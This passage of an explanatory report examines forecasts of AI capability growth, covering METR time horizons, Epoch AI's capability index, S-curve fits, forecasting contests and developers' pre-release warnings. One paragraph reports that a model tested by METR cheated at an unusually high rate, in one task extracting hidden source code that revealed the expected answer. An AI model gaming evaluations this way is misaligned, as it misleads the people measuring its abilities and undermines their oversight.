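where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR calls h the 50% time horizon. With h = 4 hours and β = 0.6, a model succeeds 70% of the time on one-hour tasks and 30% of the time on 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times in five, is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 24 minutes.

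The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it, and models usually finish much faster than people. A model also doesn't have an even chance on every task of that length. METR once put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also differ between fields. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

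The table gives the main values from METR's January 2026 update.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

The horizon doubled every 196 days when measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. Progress therefore seems to have sped up, but part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. On METR's earlier suite of 170 tasks, the doubling time was 165 days from 2023 and 109 days from 2024. Changing the suite lowered the estimate for GPT-4 by 35% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

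### How Epoch AI builds the ECI

No single benchmark can track progress for long, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. Epoch AI joins many benchmarks together with a formula much like METR's:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers at once from a large table of scores. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

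On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 150 and a = 0.15, a model with an ECI of 136 would score 11%, a model at 150 would score 50%, and a model at 164 would score 89%. At Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, the best score would rise from 11% to 89% in two years, while the index rose in a straight line.

The ECI covers more kinds of work than METR's time horizon, but its units have no meaning outside the index. The time horizon is easier to understand because it is measured in hours, though it depends on one organisation's tasks.

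### Extending the line by 73 days

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5. Someone who trusted METR's trend could have forecast its horizon as

320 minutes × 2^(73 ÷ doubling time in days)

The table gives the result for each doubling time, and the result of extending the same line for two years.

| Doubling time | Forecast after 73 days | Forecast after two years |
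|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 9.4 hours | 1,570 hours |
| 131 days | 7.9 hours | 250 hours |
| 196 days | 6.9 hours | 70 hours |

METR's value for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, above all three forecasts. But the starting value for Opus 4.5 was very uncertain, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. Extrapolating that interval at a doubling time of 89 days gives 5 to 21 hours for Opus 4.6, and METR's value falls well inside that range.

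METR also corrected its method after the figure of 320 minutes and before the figure of 11 hours 59 minutes. Until 3 March 2026, its program included a penalty that made the fitted curves too shallow, and removing it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If the correction lowered the starting value by the full 20%, the fastest forecast would drop from 9.4 to 7.5 hours, even further below the later figure.

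The miss also almost disappears if only METR's private tasks are counted. That is a reasonable choice because METR has published about 15% of its tasks, and a developer could have trained on them. When Barry used only the private tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by almost five hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, between the two slower forecasts. Most of the drop came from four research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 succeeded at least 86% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thought the high scores were probably genuine.

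One new model is therefore weak evidence about which doubling time is right. Forecasts for two years ahead range from under two working weeks to more than nine working months, depending on the doubling time used. Kwa argues that METR's data are good for estimating the long-run slope but poor for ranking neighbouring models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* similarly notes that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable.

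### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR also needs longer tasks that the model mostly fails. In early 2026, its suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours. Only five of the 31 had measured human completion times, and METR used estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

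When a model's horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, its results on easy tasks can distort the estimate. Barry changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. A few failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length, and the suite has no very long tasks whose results would correct this.

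The estimated lengths of the long tasks are also doubtful. Barry found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are likely to be too high, because tasks whose lengths were overestimated are more likely to be among them. When Barry tried to correct for this, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by about a third, but he considered the correction very uncertain.

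Models also began to cheat more. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR said the model's horizon depended heavily on how it treated attempts to cheat.

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information as reporting that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working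 week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

These second-hand figures allow a rough test over a longer period. OpenAI began to release Astra 283 days after Opus 4.5 came out. If we start again from 320 minutes, doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days give 48, 24 and 15 hours. If "a working week" means about 40 hours, growth was much closer to the 89-day trend than to the 196-day one. A forecast from the long-run trend since 2019, which METR had treated as its main result, would have been much too low.

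### Has growth already passed its turning point?

Exponential growth can't continue forever, and the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and put its turning point at 6 June 2025. On this curve, the horizon gains the most minutes per month at that date, then grows more slowly and levels off.

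A curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at the turning point. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, so the ceiling would have been very roughly 200 minutes.

The result depends heavily on how the curve's errors are measured. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizon in minutes. Suppose a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of 10 minutes instead of 5, and GPT-5 a horizon of 125 minutes instead of 138. In minutes, the squared errors are 25 and 169, so GPT-5's small relative error counts almost seven times as much as GPT-4's large one. In logarithms, GPT-4's squared error is about 50 times GPT-5's.

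A curve fitted to horizons in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. Their horizons had climbed in a nearly straight line since late 2024, which an S-curve can match because its middle is nearly straight. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR had not chosen its curve to minimise that error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

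They also offer a reason to expect a slowdown. In their second model, the horizon is the product of two technologies:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base term covers pretraining and ordinary post-training, the reasoning term covers the newer methods that began with o1, and each follows its own S-curve. Because the horizon is the product of the two terms, it can keep growing after one of them stalls. If the base term doubles in the first year and the reasoning term doubles in the second, with each flat in the other year, the horizon doubles in both years. The horizon alone would then look like an unbroken exponential, even though its growth depended on a new technology arriving in time.

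They estimated the turning point at 21 November 2024 for the base technology and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Their model and METR's line gave similar forecasts for dates up to about July 2026, after which the model predicted a plateau unless there was another breakthrough.

The paper's forecasts soon looked too low. Its list of models ends with one released in November 2025. That December, seven weeks before the paper's date, METR published a horizon of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, with an interval wide enough to include a ceiling of 200 minutes. Opus 4.6 was much harder to reconcile with that ceiling, since its horizon was 431 minutes even on the private tasks alone. The two-technology forecast was also too low. METR's original trend, which doubled every seven months, would take the last model on the paper's list from 173 minutes to about six hours by July 2026, but Opus 4.6 had already passed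 six hours in February.

The idea behind the second model is more plausible than its dates. Growth may well depend on a series of new methods, and a new fit could put the turning point later. But then the model can't be used to predict a slowdown until growth has visibly slowed. METR says it doesn't fit S-curves because, with data from only the left side of the curve, tiny differences produce wildly different ceilings. For the same reason, METR's data can't rule out a ceiling a little above the latest model.

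Ge and colleagues described their work as a plausible alternative, not a rebuttal. The version for a 2026 machine-learning conference, *Position*, has a firmer subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". Its abstract still says that the turning point has passed.

### How long should an unexplained trend last?

Alexander used the episode as his main example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential ends but objects to assuming that it ends just when someone is analyzing it. Official forecasters have repeatedly and wrongly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off the next year and that birth rates would stop falling.

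He thinks the best forecast comes from understanding what drives a trend, as an epidemiologist can work out when an infection will run out of people to infect. Someone who knows nothing about the causes should use Lindy's law, which he also applied to new paradigms, and expect the trend to continue for about as long as it already has. Counting from 2019, AI has improved rapidly for seven years, so by this rule the trend has an even chance of lasting at least seven more. The chance that it ends within two years is 2 ÷ (7 + 2), or 22%.

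The rule is right about half the time if people apply it at random moments in a trend's life. In another of Alexander's examples, the official air speed record rose from 41 km/h in 1906 to about 3,500 km/h in 1976, and nobody has broken it since. The rule would have underestimated how much longer the climb would last if applied before 1941, and overestimated it after that. In 1976 it would have predicted another 70 years. But people tend to apply the rule once a trend has become famous and expensive, which may be late in its life.

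The answer also depends on when the trend began. METR's figures show faster growth from 2024, and a change in the growth rate is the kind of event the rule is meant to predict. If the present trend is only two and a half years old, the chance of another change within two years is 44%, twice Alexander's figure. The rule also doesn't predict whether growth will speed up or slow down. A forecaster who applied it in 2023 to four years of steady growth would have been right to expect a change before long, but could not have learned from the rule that growth would speed up.

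Alexander's rule is a fair reply to someone who announces a plateau without giving a reason. But it is weak evidence for any particular date, and any real knowledge of the supply of money, chips and ideas outweighs it.

### Curves that agree about the past

The dispute is hard to settle because several curves fit METR's data. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, analysed the results with a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together. He then tried four curves for ability over time. A straight line means the horizon grows exponentially. A quadratic curve means that growth speeds up, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off.

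All four fitted the existing results about equally well. The table gives his average date for reaching each horizon at 50% success, with the 95% interval in brackets.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
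| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Judging by his doubling time of 4.3 months, Moss counts a month as about 730 hours, over four times the working month of 167 hours that METR uses. Some forecasters use a horizon of 125 years as the point at which AI could take over programming.

The intervals measure only the uncertainty within each curve. The straight-line row alone suggests that the date for 125 years is known to within about two and a half years, but choosing a different curve moves the date by a similar amount or gives no date at all. Moss concludes that the choice of curve depends on the forecaster's prior beliefs. Kwa mentions one argument for acceleration, which is that an AI able to do anything a person can do would have no limit on its horizon, so the curve would have to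 become steeper than an exponential before then. Even if this is true, it doesn't show when the curve would start to steepen.

Moss also claimed that METR overstates the 80% horizon about tenfold, because tasks of the same length vary a great deal in difficulty. METR's researchers disputed this in the comments, arguing that their simpler curve already accounts for some of this variation because it doesn't separate length from difficulty. One of them had built a similar model and got 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. Moss withdrew part of his criticism of METR's method but kept his own estimate.

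### What a tenfold rise is worth

On METR's chart, equal vertical distances represent equal multiples of task length, but not necessarily equal gains in ability. *How to game the METR plot*, published in December 2025 by a writer using the name shash42, pointed out that leading models' horizons that year were between one and four hours, a range in which METR's original suite had only 14 tasks. One or two extra successes there could raise a model's horizon considerably. The writer also reproduced the exponential trend from each model's overall success rate, without knowing which tasks it had solved.

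One commenter pointed out that Opus 4.5 succeeded about 75% of the time and GPT-5 about 70%, yet Opus 4.5 had twice the time horizon. The same results could therefore be reported as a doubling of ability or as a gain of five percentage points. A METR employee replied that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the curve METR fits, since other curves also produce it. METR spaced its tasks so that each step up multiplies the task length, and models' scores on those tasks improve at a steady rate. The growth in hours is real as long as longer tasks are harder for models.

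Nguyen and Fithian tested that condition in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026). METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship between time and difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty rose steadily with task length up to about 2 minutes, hardly at all from 2 to 30 minutes, and steadily again after that.

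A model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both rises are tenfold and look the same on the chart. Models of GPT-4's generation were in the flat stretch. For six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new curves fit the results visibly better than METR's, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. On all 12 measures the researchers tried, the new statistical models also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the best version of METR's method did.

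Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it to hours, and after they rescaled the axis, the points matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's line may therefore track ability well, even if "time horizon" is a slightly inaccurate name for what it measures.

The result matters more for forecasts, because nobody knows how difficulty rises with task length beyond 30 hours. If there is another range where difficulty barely rises, a small gain in ability could take a model from a horizon of a few days to one of several weeks, and the chart would show a large jump. If difficulty rises steeply instead, the chart would look flat even though models were improving.

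### Jumps in the ECI record

The ECI does not convert ability into hours, so it avoids this problem and is better for detecting sudden gains. Its two largest steps came in the last four months of 2024, with OpenAI's o1-preview and then o1. The step to o1 alone equalled about a year's progress at the slower rate of models without reasoning. A forecast that extended the old trend from mid-2024 would have underestimated both models, and later models by a growing margin, because the rate of progress had also increased.

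The public models of 2026 produced nothing comparable. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is slightly faster than Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024.

The two measures show a similar pace. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, that horizon would double every 4.3 months, as Moss found for the 50% horizon. At 16.4 points a year, it would double every 3.7 months, close to the 3.6 months reported in November. This agreement is partly expected, because the rule is based on models that METR had already tested.

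After an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's version of the index, by contrast, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That estimate includes several models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

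METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Naam adds that Anthropic had been behind its rivals and was partly catching up, which would make its own trend line steeper without raising the overall record. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily decide between these explanations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

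### From test tasks to real work

A trend that continues on METR's tasks can still be a poor guide to what models will do in an office. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can mark, and developers use similar tasks for reinforcement learning. The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

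Naam compared the chart with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their staff's use of AI. After adjusting upward for unclear instructions and faulty tools, he estimates an 80%-success horizon on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR's units are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and a specialist who knows the code may finish it up to ten times as fast. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would suggest.

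OpenAI's figures look closer to the trend at lower success rates. Its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 46% by its November report. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, they went from 13% to 35%. They now do better on these longer tasks than they did in March on tasks half as long, so the length they can handle at these success rates has more than doubled in about eight months. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. Success rates also vary with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

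## How well have people forecast new capability levels?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked professional forecasters how well the best AI systems would do on four benchmarks over the next four years. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH is a set of problems from school mathematics contests, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. The forecasters entered their predictions on Hypermind, a commercial platform, and competed for a prize pool of $5,000 per question.

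### The MATH contest

*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise from 6.9% at the start of the contest to 12.7% by 30 June 2022. It rose to 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. They had not expected a score above 50% on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly fast. But models improved more slowly than forecast at classifying images altered to fool them.

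Hypermind's software limited how wide a range the forecasters could enter, which made them look more overconfident than they were. Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Steinhardt paid separately, had no such limit. It had given a score above 50.3% by 2026 only about a one in four chance.

The MATH result depended on a single release, Google's model Minerva, which came out on the day the forecasts fell due. If Minerva had come out a day later, the best score on record at the deadline would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

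Steinhardt and the other creators of the MATH benchmark had written that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and that large gains would need new algorithms. To make Minerva, Google trained PaLM further on mathematical text, then had it write out its working and took the most common of many answers. Someone who extrapolated from model size alone would have missed this gain, and later the gain from o1.

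Forecasters did better the following year. Steinhardt registered his own predictions in July 2022 and checked them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The top score on MATH was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the top score on MMLU was 86%, somewhat above it. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two models that already existed at the time would have scored 74.2%.

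Steinhardt also checked whether his reasoning had been right. He had correctly expected most of the gain on MMLU to come from scale, but for MATH he had forgotten that larger models usually train on more data too. One method would have added about 10 points on MATH, but it used training data that the contest did not allow. GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH soon afterwards by running code, which the rules also excluded.

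### Benchmarks and revenue in 2025

A larger test began in late 2024, when the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with the outcomes. Most of them had worked or studied in AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

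| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; 1 matches an expert solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
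| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exact, but some respondents had an advantage. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 partway through. That model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to about 72%, so people who answered late had much smaller gains left to predict.

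Respondents were forecasting the best reported score on Cybench, which depends on what companies choose to publish as well as on what models can do. Their error came partly from misjudging those choices. Many thought developers would avoid reporting a high hacking score because it would bring unwelcome scrutiny.

Respondents' largest error was to underestimate revenue. This was only partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. The true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and tripling it, as the more optimistic respondents might have done, gives $19.2 billion, which is still too low. Respondents overestimated public concern. Epoch AI suggests that people forecast benchmarks better because they have more good data to extrapolate from. In mathematics, AI's effect is now visible outside the tests. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints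 acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise in cybersecurity, 65% in autonomy and 30% in chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three rose. The average squared error of those probabilities is

(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26

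Answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better. Three questions are far too few to show a lack of skill, but they give no evidence of skill either.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the year's results about as accurately as those who expected it later. Both groups can be right about next year's scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter, so accuracy on the survey is weak evidence for either group's longer-term forecast.

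### Panels of experts

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters" (people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests) how likely an AI system was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Google's Gemini did it in July 2025. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters also gave a 5% chance that the best score on the MATH benchmark would exceed 55% in 2024. The best score passed 55% a year early. Steinhardt notes that the superforecasters had not taken account of Minerva, which came out around the time they were answering.

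The institute's current panel has also underestimated AI progress in programming. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on programming contests, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

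That apparent five years of progress in a few weeks is based on only 15 hard problems. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while the four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. Five successes in 15 are compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The panel's question also takes the highest score on any of the changing problem sets, so a lucky result counts permanently. The forecast for 2026 was too low by the question's rules, but how far it underestimated the models' ability is much less clear.

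The panel also forecast the best METR 80% time horizon by the end of 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best value was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

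The experts' figure was still slightly above the record, but it allowed for almost no growth in the remaining seven months. The experts gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. If the horizon doubled every four months from May, it would reach eight hours in late October 2026.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Scores on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, rose from 5 or 6% to nearly 100% in 14 months. Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. Bets on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, show what its users expected in between. The price of a bet serves as an estimate of the event's probability.

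| Date | Best score known | Manifold's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 13% | For the end of 2025: 50% chance of 10–20%, 28% chance of 20–30% |
| 21 December 2025 | 18.8% | |
| 23 February 2026 | | For the end of 2026: 60–70% most likely, 13% chance of 80% or more |
| 9 May 2026 | 38% | For the end of 2026: 60–70% most likely, 16% chance of 80% or more |
| 16 June 2026 | | 98.9% chance of 80% or more during 2026 |
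| September 2026 | 97.6% (corrected version) | |

The forecast a few months ahead was good. In October, bettors in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* thought 10–20% was the most likely range, and the best score ten days before the end of the year was 18.8%, according to Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI*. The forecast for 2026 was much too low. In both February and May, bettors in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* expected rapid progress but gave only a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more. Five weeks after the May forecast, users of a Manifold market on the same test were almost certain that a model would reach 80%.

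Epoch AI changed the test during those weeks. On 12 June, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven others, so 19 had some fault, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If every fault would have caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, even a perfect mathematician could have scored no more than 62% on the old version. The bettors knew that an updated version might count, but they could hardly have known how many problems were faulty. More of their error may therefore have come from misjudging the test than from misjudging the models. Comparing one model's scores on both versions would help separate the two errors.

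OpenAI's access to some of the problems also makes the scores harder to interpret. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems with their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Only Epoch AI has the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of those 20, so access does not explain that model's results.

Epoch AI has also tried to forecast progress by counting the problems that any model has solved at least once. If a model can find the right idea once, a later model can probably find it reliably. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that models had together solved 57% of all FrontierMath problems, when the best single run had scored 29%. The method gave little warning on FrontierMath's Tier 4, where by early May 2026 models had together solved 42% of the problems,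 barely more than the best model's 38%.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Other forecasters expected too much. In 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single person the next year, a prediction that *2025 in AI predictions* rates mostly false. The AI researcher Aidan McLaughlin gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, in 2025. None did. A single miss at 60% is not surprising, but few mathematicians would have put the chance nearly that high.

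*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over programming and then reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario's predictions for 2025 and concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The grades for individual predictions varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October rather than in June as predicted. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by one of the authors' curves and 0.66 times the pace predicted by another, which they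 had originally published with an error.

The overall figure of 65% is an average across categories, such as compute and revenue. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a higher figure, 75%, because seven of them were about compute, which grew mostly on schedule. The authors prefer the lower figure because they consider compute less informative than direct measures of ability.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in mid-2026. Part of the rise came from dropping some older predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, where the SWE-bench forecast had been badly wrong. One of the forecasters' clearer misses for 2026 was a prediction that China would merge its AI companies' work into a national project.

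Forecasts of when AI will automate research have moved in both directions. At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, put the chance of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 at 25%. By August he had lowered it to about 15%, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The *AI 2027* team also moved its dates later during 2025. Then several models in a row exceeded Greenblatt's expectations, as he explains in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

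Nobody can check the accuracy of these dates yet. But a forecaster who moves a date later after eight months, then earlier again after another six, is responding strongly to each new group of models. The date given in any one month therefore deserves little confidence.

### Ten tasks for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the report on brains and compute, came third in the 2025 survey. She published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026, and expected the best ECI score to reach 169 by the end of the year. Astra had reached 167 by September, so that forecast was close and perhaps slightly low.

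*I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) revises an earlier forecast for METR's 50% time horizon. The original forecast was 24 hours, with 40 hours as a high estimate. By early March, 24 hours looked much too low, and the new guess was over 100 hours. November press reports put the best models at about a working week. If that is right, the original forecast was too low and the new guess may prove too high.

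She also named ten tasks. She thought AI had an 80% chance of managing each of five of them by December, and a 20% chance for each of the other five. She checked these forecasts as of 13 August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

| Field | 80% chance | Status | 20% chance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
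| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a short film of festival quality | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguable |

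Agents had already settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs that software could check, so the doubt about the last task is whether AI can explain its results. Cotra judged that progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecast, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule. Overall, she thought the milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted.

Her probabilities were more accurate than that verdict suggests. They implied that models would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By mid-August, models had completed two or three of the easier tasks and perhaps one of the harder ones. The successes were mostly in mathematics and games, and there was no known example of an AI organising a birthday party. An accurate forecast of the ECI would not have predicted which tasks models would complete first.

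Cotra relied heavily on two AI models to help with the scoring. She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

### What developers know before release

Developers can test a model before outsiders know about it, which may help them forecast its capabilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in its safety framework. A model at this level can, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 1 September, OpenAI said Astra had reached that level.

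The first statement was a warning about a model that OpenAI had already built and was using internally, not a prediction calculated from smaller models. With GPT-4, by contrast, OpenAI recorded predictions of programming scores before training had finished. "Cannot rule out" also gives no probability. It is consistent with a 5% chance or a 95% chance, so nobody can later judge it right or wrong. The wording is reasonable for a safety decision, because a modest chance of danger can justify precautions, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could have foreseen the capability before training the model.

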